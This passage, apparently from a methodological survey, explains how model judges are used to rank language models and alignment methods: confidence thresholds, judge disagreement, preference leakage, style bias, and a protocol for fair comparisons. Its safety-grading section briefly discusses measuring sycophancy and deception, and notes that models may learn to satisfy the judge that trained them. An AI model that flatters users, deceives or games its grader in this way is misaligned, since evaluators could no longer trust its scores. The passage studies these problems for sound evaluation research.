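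3. Start with a strict confidence threshold and lower it in steps. At each step, count how often the accepted verdicts contradict people and calculate an upper limit for the true rate.
4. Stop before the upper limit exceeds the permitted error rate, α.
5. Pass the remaining comparisons to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold. Those that no judge can decide stay undecided.

The guarantee is that

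P(judge matches the human majority, given that its confidence meets the threshold) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted risk of an unlucky sample of labels. For example, if 20 of 200 accepted verdicts contradict people, the observed error rate is 10%, but the upper limit with δ = 0.1 is about 13%. The threshold passes if α is 15% but not if it is 12%.

With a target of 85% agreement on Chatbot Arena, the method decided 63.2% of comparisons and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random trials. When GPT-4 Turbo's threshold was chosen from the observed error rate, without the upper limit, only 54.4% of trials met the target. The judges are now outdated, but the method works with any judge.

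Jung and colleagues send hard cases to stronger judges rather than to people, but the undecided cases are natural candidates for human review. They seem to be harder for people too. On average, 81.5% of people chose the majority's answer in the undecided cases, compared with 90.2% in the others.

The method saves little work on small benchmarks. At the rates above, if people label every undecided comparison, a benchmark of 1,000 comparisons needs about 370 labels plus the original 500. For 10,000 comparisons, the total is about 4,200 labels.

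The guarantee assumes that the labelled sample comes from the same source as the new comparisons, which may not be true when a new model is added. In a test where the sample and the new comparisons involved different models, the method still met its target more than 90% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that errors generally become more common as the threshold falls, and that the human majority is right.

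Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee limits the average error rate of the verdicts but doesn't ensure that the ranking is correct. The permitted errors, up to 15% of verdicts, could all favour one model. Dropping the undecided comparisons could also distort the ranking if one model has more of them. Human labels are most useful for the ranking when they cover random prompts for pairs of models that remain tied. A smaller set of human labels for pairs that the judges agree on can reveal errors the judges share.

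### Whether judges disagree where people do

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested whether models disagree on the same cases as people do. For 14 political science tasks, such as deciding whether a text was about gun control, the three researchers and 13 models independently labelled 100 texts using the same instructions.

The measure of disagreement among the models was 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

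| Tasks | People unanimous | People split |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.085 | 0.239 |

A value of 0.26 corresponds to two dissenters among 13 models, so about two models typically dissented on texts that divided people, and fewer than one on the rest.

Unclear instructions caused some of the disagreement. When the researchers clarified the instructions for one task, agreement among people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, and most of the recent models also agreed more with people. When judges disagree, the rubric may therefore need rewriting before anyone decides which judge is right.

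These tasks involved labelling texts, not choosing the better of two answers, and other studies found weaker links. In Kohli's study of sentence pairs, disagreement among the nine judges had a correlation of only 0.30 with disagreement among 100 people. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found at best a weak correlation between one judge's uncertainty and human disagreement on 961 MT-Bench comparisons. A split panel is a good reason to check an answer, but it doesn't show that people would disagree about it too.

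### Should disagreement be averaged away?

The argument for averaging the judges' results is that each model has one true quality, which every judge measures with some error. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* takes this view and weights judges by their sensitivity. In its simulations, treating all judges as equally sensitive produced confidence intervals that missed the true scores more often as the data grew.

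There is some evidence that averaging helps. In the study of six models that ranked one another, seven of the eight combined rankings matched the human ranking better than any single judge did. Someone who has to choose one model also needs a single answer, which a list of conflicting rankings doesn't provide.

One reason to report disagreement between judges is that it can contain information that averaging destroys. Yu and colleagues simulated six judges that were reliable on mathematics and three that were reliable on coding, each nearly random on the other subject. Simple pooling never recovered the correct ranking in 50 runs, while weighting by sensitivity recovered it in 35. Their method, which also estimates systematic disagreement, recovered it in 48. They built this disagreement into the data, so the simulation shows that pooling can fail but doesn't measure how often it fails in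 practice.

People don't share a single ranking either. In the study by Bhat and colleagues, American marketing professionals tended to favour OpenAI's o3, while British and Australian ones tended to favour DeepSeek Chat, though the differences were small. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared three judges with experts and with paid crowd workers. All three agreed more with the crowd workers, so a judge's measured accuracy depends partly on whom the researchers hired.

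But reporting every judge's ranking can make a bias look like a legitimate point of view. A judge that rewards padding has a systematic preference, and statistics can't reliably distinguish it from a legitimate one. A large enough bias can overwhelm even a model designed to handle disagreement. When Yu and colleagues added a biased source with about as many verdicts as the rest of the panel combined, the correlation between their new ranking and the original fell to between 0.17 and 0.62 on three datasets and to −0.33 on a fourth.

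What to conclude depends on what the judges disagree about. If a question has a correct answer, at least one of two conflicting verdicts is wrong, and it makes sense to check the answer or give more weight to accurate judges. If some judges prefer brevity and others prefer completeness, and people are divided in the same way, separate rankings are more informative than an average that may suit neither group. When nobody knows which case applies, the models should be treated as tied.

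### Agreement can mislead too

Judges that share an error will agree with each other. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges agreed moderately, with a kappa of about 0.47 in one condition. People chose the first answer, the second or a tie, and the judges' majority vote matched that choice only 48% to 50% of the time.

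A partial ranking has the same weakness, because all the judges may order a pair the same way and still be wrong. Removing the rubric criteria on which judges disagree would increase agreement without making the remaining verdicts more accurate.

| Observed pattern | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Every judge places A above B beyond noise, and human labels or an automatic checker agree | A is better than B on this benchmark |
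| Every judge places A above B beyond noise, but there are no reference labels | A ranks higher under these judges, who may share a bias |
| The order changes when the same judges grade again | A and B are tied until there are more prompts |
| One judge consistently disagrees with the others | No firm order until reference labels show who is right |
| Only A's own judge or a related one places A first | Use the neutral judges' order |
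| Groups of judges split over a real quality, such as brevity | Each model is better for a stated purpose, with no overall winner |
| Majority votes form a cycle, or the winner changes with the combining rule | No overall winner; report the settled pairs |

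## Comparing alignment methods with model judges

Alignment methods train a language model to follow instructions and to answer in ways that people prefer. To compare methods, researchers usually train a copy of the same starting model with each method and rank the copies by their win rates under a single judge. The copies are often close in quality, so changing the judge can easily reorder them. The training data may also have come from the judge or a related model, which can give one method an unfair advantage.

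### The usual experiment

Many alignment methods learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Two of the best known are:

- **DPO** (direct preference optimization) makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.
- **SimPO** (simple preference optimization) drops the frozen copy, scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, and asks the preferred answer to lead by a set margin.

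Both minimise −ln σ(z), where σ is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l,

DPO: z = β[ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))]

SimPO: z = β[ln π(w)/|w| − ln π(l)/|l|] − γ

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the frozen copy's probability, |w| is the answer's length in tokens, and β and γ are settings the researchers choose.

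In *AlphaPO*, Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared DPO and SimPO with their own AlphaPO method, which changes the shape of SimPO's reward. The table shows results for two of their starting models.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 36.84% | 39.18% | 34.1% (31.5 to 35.9) |
| Llama 3 8B | SimPO | 36.90% | 42.05% | 32.8% (30.5 to 34.9) |
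| Llama 3 8B | AlphaPO | 40.97% | 45.37% | 34.6% (32.9 to 37.1) |
| Gemma 2 9B | DPO | 65.77% | 67.83% | 60.7% (58.3 to 63.3) |
| Gemma 2 9B | SimPO | 67.36% | 73.72% | 59.0% (56.7 to 61.5) |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlphaPO | 65.89% | 74.13% | 57.7% (55.6 to 60.4) |

With Llama, SimPO beats DPO by 2.9 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 but trails it by 1.3 points on Arena-Hard. With Gemma, the two benchmarks rank the three methods in opposite orders. Both benchmarks use GPT-4 Turbo as the default judge, so these results show that the ranking depends on the benchmark, but not whether it also depends on the judge.

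Length explains much of the disagreement. With Llama, SimPO and DPO tie on the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate, so almost all of SimPO's lead comes from the correction for length. SimPO's answers are shorter, and the Arena-Hard scores here do not adjust for that. Noise may explain the rest, since the Arena-Hard intervals overlap for every pair of methods in the table.

Tuning can also favour one method over another. Gupta and colleagues took DPO's settings from earlier work, but searched for better settings for AlphaPO and reported the best runs. They tracked AlpacaEval 2 scores as they varied AlphaPO's settings, so the benchmark wasn't an independent test. If someone tries ten equally good settings whose scores differ only by independent noise, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

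### A lead of half a point

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposed CPO, which adds a margin to DPO's formula. The paper compared CPO with nine other methods for training Llama 3 8B. CPO had the highest raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, at 25.15%, compared with 24.60% for DPO.

That lead of 0.55 points is about 4.4 net wins on 805 prompts. Yang and colleagues give no standard error for it, but the AlpacaEval 2 standard errors in the AlphaPO study range from 1.25 to 1.47 points. If each win rate has a standard error of 1.4, and r is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts, the standard error of the difference is

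1.4 × √(2(1 − r))

Treating the two win rates as independent sets r to 0. Pairing by prompt, which means subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt before averaging, uses the actual correlation. Both models usually do well on the easy prompts and badly on the hard ones, so pairing tends to shrink the margin of error:

| Correlation between the models' scores | 95% margin of error for the difference |
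|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 points |
| 0.5 | 2.7 points |
| 0.8 | 1.7 points |
| 0.98 | 0.55 points |

The half-point lead would therefore be distinguishable from zero only if the two models' scores were almost perfectly correlated. The evidence for CPO is stronger on Arena-Hard. CPO scored 32.6% there and DPO scored 28.9%, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. CPO's lead over SimPO, which scored 30.0%, is less certain.

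Pairing removes noise from the choice of prompts but not from training. Retraining a model with a different random seed changes details such as the order of the examples, so the new model will give different answers and may get a different win rate. Scores from one training run per method can show that one trained model beats another, but not that its training method is better.

Yang and colleagues also had to change judges during the study, from GPT-4 Turbo for the main results to GPT-4.1 for the additional AlpacaEval 2 experiments, because OpenAI retired the version of GPT-4 Turbo they had used. At the same main setting, CPO's length-controlled win rate was 26.57% under GPT-4 Turbo and 33.97% under GPT-4.1. The change of judge may not explain the whole 7.4-point difference, because the two judges graded different answers, whose average length fell from 1,879 to 1,702. But the difference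 shows why a new method's score under GPT-4.1 shouldn't be compared with an old method's score under GPT-4 Turbo.

Copying a baseline score from another paper is risky even when both papers use the same judge. Gupta et al. and Yang et al. both trained Llama 3 8B on pairs ranked by the same reward model, but DPO's length-controlled win rate was 47.2% in Gupta et al. and 25.1% in Yang et al. This 22-point gap is far larger than the gap between DPO and SimPO in either study.

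### When the judge has shaped the training data

Preference leakage is an advantage a candidate gains because its training data came from the judge or a related model. The candidate may learn the judge's preferences along with anything useful in the data. Self-preference tests can miss this, because the judge didn't write the candidate's answers and the two models may have different developers.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for preference leakage using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which are all now outdated.

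1. Each of the three models answered the same 30,000 prompts.
2. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They used versions of these "student" models without instruction training, so that the students hadn't already learned from other chatbots.
3. The students of different teachers answered the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 prompts, and the three teachers judged them in pairs.

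Suppose GPT-4o's student meets Gemini's student and wins a share a of comparisons under the GPT-4o judge and a share b under the Gemini judge. With ties counted as half a win, the preference leakage score simplifies to

½[(a − b)/(a + b) + (a − b)/(2 − a − b)]

If a and b add up to 1, the score is a − b, which is how much the win rate changes when the judge is swapped. For example, a score of 24% could mean that each student wins 62% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other teacher is, so changing the judge changes the winner.

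| The two teachers, who are also the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may prefer similar answers, in which case each would favour both of their students, and swapping one judge for the other would not reveal the preference. The score also can't show which of two judges is responsible. If GPT-4o's student won 74% under GPT-4o and 50% under Gemini, the score would be about 25%, even though only one judge had a preference. A third judge, unrelated to either teacher, would help distinguish these cases.

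The researchers then varied how the training data related to the judges, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families:

| Source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote them, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge wrote them, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
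| A more distant relative wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge chose between other models' answers, for DPO training | 5.2% |
| The prompt included four of the judge's answers as examples, with no training on them | −2.7% |

The scores for students of the judge show that leakage can persist through an extra generation of training. Checking which model wrote a dataset can therefore miss leakage, because that model may have learned from the judge. The 2.8% for distant relatives may be too low, however, because the judges in that test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were weak. Weak judges give noisier verdicts, which pull both win rates towards 50%.

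DPO's score of 5.2% is well below the 23.6% for supervised training, in which the student imitates complete answers. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method, but the data changed too. In the DPO test, a model from the judge's family only chose between two answers, and a choice carries less of the family's style than a full answer. Still, a 5-point swing is about ten times CPO's half-point lead.

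Leakage can affect a comparison even when every method uses the same data. Suppose that fully learning the judge's preferences adds 10 points to a method's score, and that method A learns 60% of them while method B learns 30%. Method A then gains 3 points over B without writing better answers. If both methods learned the same share, neither would gain an advantage.

Judges can't reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked. Their accuracy was between 30% and 53%, and guessing would give about 50%. A small text classifier trained on the students' answers identified with 82.4% accuracy which of three students had written an answer, so the students did inherit recognisable patterns.

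Rewriting the answers before grading removed part of the effect. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model neutralised the style, and to 9.8% when it neutralised the formatting. For Llama and Gemini, it fell only from 18.8% to about 14.5% with either rewrite. The effect was smallest on mathematics questions and larger on writing and programming.

Li and colleagues also tested corrections on human-labelled comparisons in which GPT-4 judged its own students, such as Vicuna. They calculated how often GPT-4 chose the student when people preferred its rival, minus how often it chose the rival when people preferred the student. This difference was 17.8 points without correction. Telling the judge about the bias left it nearly unchanged at 18.3, step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6, and adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples lowered it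 to 7.3. An unrelated judge might avoid the bias entirely if it doesn't share the teacher's preferences.

### Comparisons that used two judges

A second judge is the simplest protection, but few of the comparisons above used one. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) used two judges. The paper modifies GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each according to how far it scores above the group's average. The modified version, P-GRPO, instead compares each answer's score with the past average for users who have similar preferences.

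The judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 2 27B, compared P-GRPO's answers with GRPO's on song descriptions (KGRec) and book reviews (Goodreads). Wang and colleagues repeated the test with three versions of the grading prompt. The table shows P-GRPO's win rate.

| Grading prompt | Songs, GPT-OSS judge | Songs, Gemma judge | Books, GPT-OSS judge | Books, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 51.8% | 52.6% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
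| Structured | 54.6% | 55.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Strict criteria | 50.1% | 56.0% | 68.3% | 67.3% |

P-GRPO wins in all 12 cases, even though the judges agreed only moderately on individual comparisons, with a kappa of 0.52 on KGRec and 0.46 on Goodreads. The Goodreads result is convincing, though it covers only these two judges. The KGRec result is weaker, because a win rate of 50.1% would take nearly a million independent comparisons to distinguish from a tie. The gap between the judges also depends on the prompt. On KGRec, it is 0.8 points with the minimal prompt and 5.9 points with the strict criteria.

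Preference leakage is less of a concern here than in most comparisons because neither judge supplied the training rewards. The rewards came from a formula and a small text-comparison model that measured similarity to reference texts.

*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) also used two judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but reported only the average of the two win rates. On Llama 3 8B, the paper's method, MMPO, peaked at 63.4% and DPO at 64.5%. That gap could mean that both judges scored DPO about one point higher, or that one scored DPO 6.0 points higher and the other scored MMPO 3.7 points higher. Separate results would also help detect leakage, because GPT-4 had labelled much of the training data and is related to only one of the judges.

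Their results also show that the choice of checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from a certain point in training, can decide the winner. On a model with 360 million parameters, DPO's best checkpoint had a win rate of 71.8% and MMPO's had 67.5%. When the researchers kept the same judge but used each method's best checkpoint on tests of general ability, MMPO led 66.5% to 57.1%.

Najafi and Fyshe couldn't reproduce SimPO's advantage over DPO. They write that DPO did better in all their experiments, but in their figures for the smallest model, SimPO peaks at about 37% and DPO at 16.3%. Their results may differ from those in the AlphaPO study because of differences in model size and training set-up, so it isn't yet clear which method is better in general.

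### When a higher win rate mostly means a different style

Unrelated judges can favor the same qualities. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had four judges, now outdated, rate Arena-Hard answers on five criteria as well as overall. Across candidates, the overall scores correlated almost perfectly with style (0.999), less closely with correctness (0.88) and hardly at all with conciseness (0.11). All four judges showed this close correlation with style, so swapping one for another wouldn't have revealed it. The correlations don't prove that style caused the overall scores, because each judge produced both scores and may have adjusted one to fit the other.

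A second experiment is more direct. The researchers altered the answers of one strong candidate and measured how much of its original score it lost, with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| Change to the answers | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A wrong fact hurt the candidate's results far less than a sarcastic tone did. The shorter answers may have lost useful detail, so style may not fully explain their 63%. A stronger judge might also have detected more of the errors.

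To see what this means for alignment methods, Feuer and colleagues added a DPO stage to three versions of Llama 3 8B that had already had supervised training. They compared the change in Arena-Hard score with the change on 19 benchmarks that have known correct answers:

| First-stage training data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
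| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

DPO raised the Arena-Hard score every time, while world knowledge scores fell and instruction-following scores changed by less than their margin of error. The sizes of these changes aren't directly comparable, because Arena-Hard measures wins against another model and the other columns measure accuracy. Preference leakage may have contributed to the Arena-Hard gains, because GPT-4 helped label UltraFeedback, the dataset used in the DPO stage, and Arena-Hard's default judge was GPT-4 Turbo.

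Human preferences also explain part of the mismatch between judge scores and benchmark results, because an alignment method can please people without making a model more accurate. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores, which come from a model judge, had a correlation of 0.40 with HELM, a set of benchmarks with known answers. Human votes on Chatbot Arena had a correlation of only 0.68 with HELM.

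Among later studies, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* also found that scores for different criteria were correlated, but Soumik's tests showed that newer judges differ widely in their preference for formatting. Replacing the judge can therefore reveal some style biases, but a test with known correct answers is still the best way to find out whether a method has improved the substance of a model's answers.

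### Grading safety and behaviour

Safety scores often measure the rate of something rare, such as harmful answers, so a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. The formula for p from the section on human labels shows how this happens in an example where 1% of method A's answers and 2% of method B's are truly harmful, and each judge catches 90% of them.

| Judge | Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Measured rate for A | Measured rate for B |
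|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1% for both methods | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Judge 2 | 5% for both methods | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Judge 3 | 3% for A, 1% for B | 3.9% | 2.8% |

Replacing Judge 1 with Judge 2 triples A's measured rate of harmful answers, even though the answers are the same. B's true rate is twice A's, but its measured rate is about 1.5 times A's under Judge 1 and about 1.1 times A's under Judge 2. Under Judge 3, A's measured rate is higher than B's. This could happen if A explains at length why it won't help with a request and the judge mistakes the explanation for help.

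Judges flag few answers, so people can often check every flagged answer. With 1,000 answers per method, Judge 1 flags about 19 for method A and 28 for method B. Reading these lets people remove the false alarms but doesn't reveal the misses, so people should also read a random sample of the answers the judge passed.

Safety can also be hard to judge. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok described earlier was far less accurate on safety preferences than on RewardBench. In the study by Feuer and colleagues, most models got nearly identical safety marks on Arena-Hard, probably because its prompts seldom raise a safety problem.

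Traits such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) are even harder to grade from a single conversation. A false statement is deceptive only if the model had reason to know it was false, and agreement is sycophantic only if the model would have answered differently without the user's opinion. Researchers can test for these traits better by building the comparison into the prompts. To measure sycophancy, they can ask the same multiple-choice question twice, with the user favouring a different option each time, and have a program count how often the model's answer follows the user's. To measure deception, they can put a fact in the model's instructions and check whether its answer contradicts that fact. A judge still has to interpret free-form answers, but it no longer has to guess what information the model had.

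When a laboratory's own model grades the laboratory's models, family preference can lower their measured rates of bad behaviour. The judge may also have learned the same idea of what counts as acceptable, so it could miss the same problems. The risk depends on the claim:

- **The laboratory's model is safer than a competitor's.** The judge is related to only one of the two, so an unrelated judge should decide.
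- **The new version is safer than the old one.** Both are relatives of the judge, so some of the bias may cancel out. It won't if the judge is much closer to one version than to the other.
- **Training reduced the bad behaviour.** If the judge also supplied the training signal, the model may have learned to satisfy that judge. The final test needs a judge that played no part in training.

The bias isn't always large. In PRIMEAPE, favouritism was much weaker for safety than for overall quality, and in AgentAbstain, GPT-5.5 came last even under an OpenAI judge. Regrading the stored answers with an outside judge is an inexpensive way to check how large the bias is.

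### A protocol for comparing methods

1. **Write the decision rule first.** State which methods are competing, which result would count as a win, and how large a lead must be to matter.
2. **Trace the training data.** List every model that wrote answers, chose between them or supplied rewards, as well as the models it learned from where this is known. None of these models or their relatives should be a deciding judge.
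3. **Tune fairly.** Give each method the same number of attempts, and choose settings and checkpoints with prompts and a judge that the final test doesn't use.
4. **Train each method several times.** Five runs with different random seeds are a reasonable start.
5. **Store one answer per prompt from every run.** Use the same prompts, length limit and sampling settings for all the methods.
6. **Compare the methods directly.** Show at least three unrelated judges both answers in both orders. Have each judge regrade a sample to measure its noise.
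7. **Add a related judge as a warning.** Its verdicts don't count towards the decision, but a much larger lead under this judge suggests leakage.
8. **Collect human labels** on a random sample of prompts from every run, and add tests with checkable answers for any claim about accuracy or safety.
9. **Apply the rule as written.** If the result falls short, report a tie.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers train copies of the same starting model with methods A and B, using preference pairs labelled by a GPT model. They run each method five times and test the resulting models on 1,000 prompts. A wins if it beats B by more than the margin of error under each of three unrelated model judges, and if people also prefer its answers more than half of the time.

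The table shows A's win rate when each run of A meets one run of B:

| Judge | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated judge 1 | 56% | 53% | 57% | 55% | 54% | 55% | ±2.6 |
| Unrelated judge 2 | 55% | 52% | 56% | 55% | 52% | 54% | ±2.8 |
| Unrelated judge 3 | 53% | 49% | 53% | 51% | 49% | 51% | ±2.9 |
| GPT judge (warning only) | 62% | 59% | 63% | 60% | 61% | 61% | ±2.6 |

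The margins cover both the choice of prompts and the randomness of training. If win rates have a standard deviation of S between runs and scores have a standard deviation of D between prompts, the standard error for R runs and n prompts is approximately

√(S²/R + D²/n)

If half of the prompts end in ties and the rest split evenly, D is about 35 points. For the third judge, S is 2.0, so the standard error is √(4/5 + 1,225/1,000) = 1.42. Multiplying the standard error by just over 2 gives the margin of 2.9.

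Using more prompts can't make up for having too few runs. With S = 2.0, a single run on 1,000 prompts has a margin of about 4.6 points. Increasing the number of prompts to 10,000 lowers the margin only to about 4.1, while five runs on 1,000 prompts lower it to about 2.9.

A clearly beats B under the first two judges but not the third, so it doesn't meet the rule. Because A has to pass under every judge, the margins of error don't need to be wider to account for the number of judges, but they would if we compared more than two methods. People compared 400 pairs of answers, 80 from each run, and preferred A in 52%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. This satisfies the second condition but is too imprecise to show whether people prefer A overall. Detecting a 3-point lead would take at least 1,070 comparisons.

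The researchers should therefore report no clear winner, with signs that A may be slightly better. A leads by 11 points under the GPT judge but by an average of only 3.3 under the unrelated judges, so A may have learned more of GPT's preferences than B did. A paper with one training run and only the GPT judge could have reported a win rate of 63%.

### What to report

- The source of every training answer, label and reward, and any known relation to a judge.
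- The number of settings tried for each method, and the rule for choosing settings and checkpoints.
- The number of training runs, with the result of each one.
- The exact version of every judge, the dates of grading, the full grading prompt and the number of unreadable verdicts.
- Win rates for each judge separately, both raw and length-controlled, with the average length of each method's answers.
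- The margin of error for the difference between methods, and whether it covers prompts, training runs or both.
- How often each judge changed its verdict when it regraded the same answers or saw them in the other order.
- The number of human labels, who gave them and how well they agreed.
- Results on tests with checkable answers, including any that got worse.
- The decision rule, the date the researchers fixed it and any departures from it.
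- The stored answers and verdicts, so that others can regrade them with a new judge.
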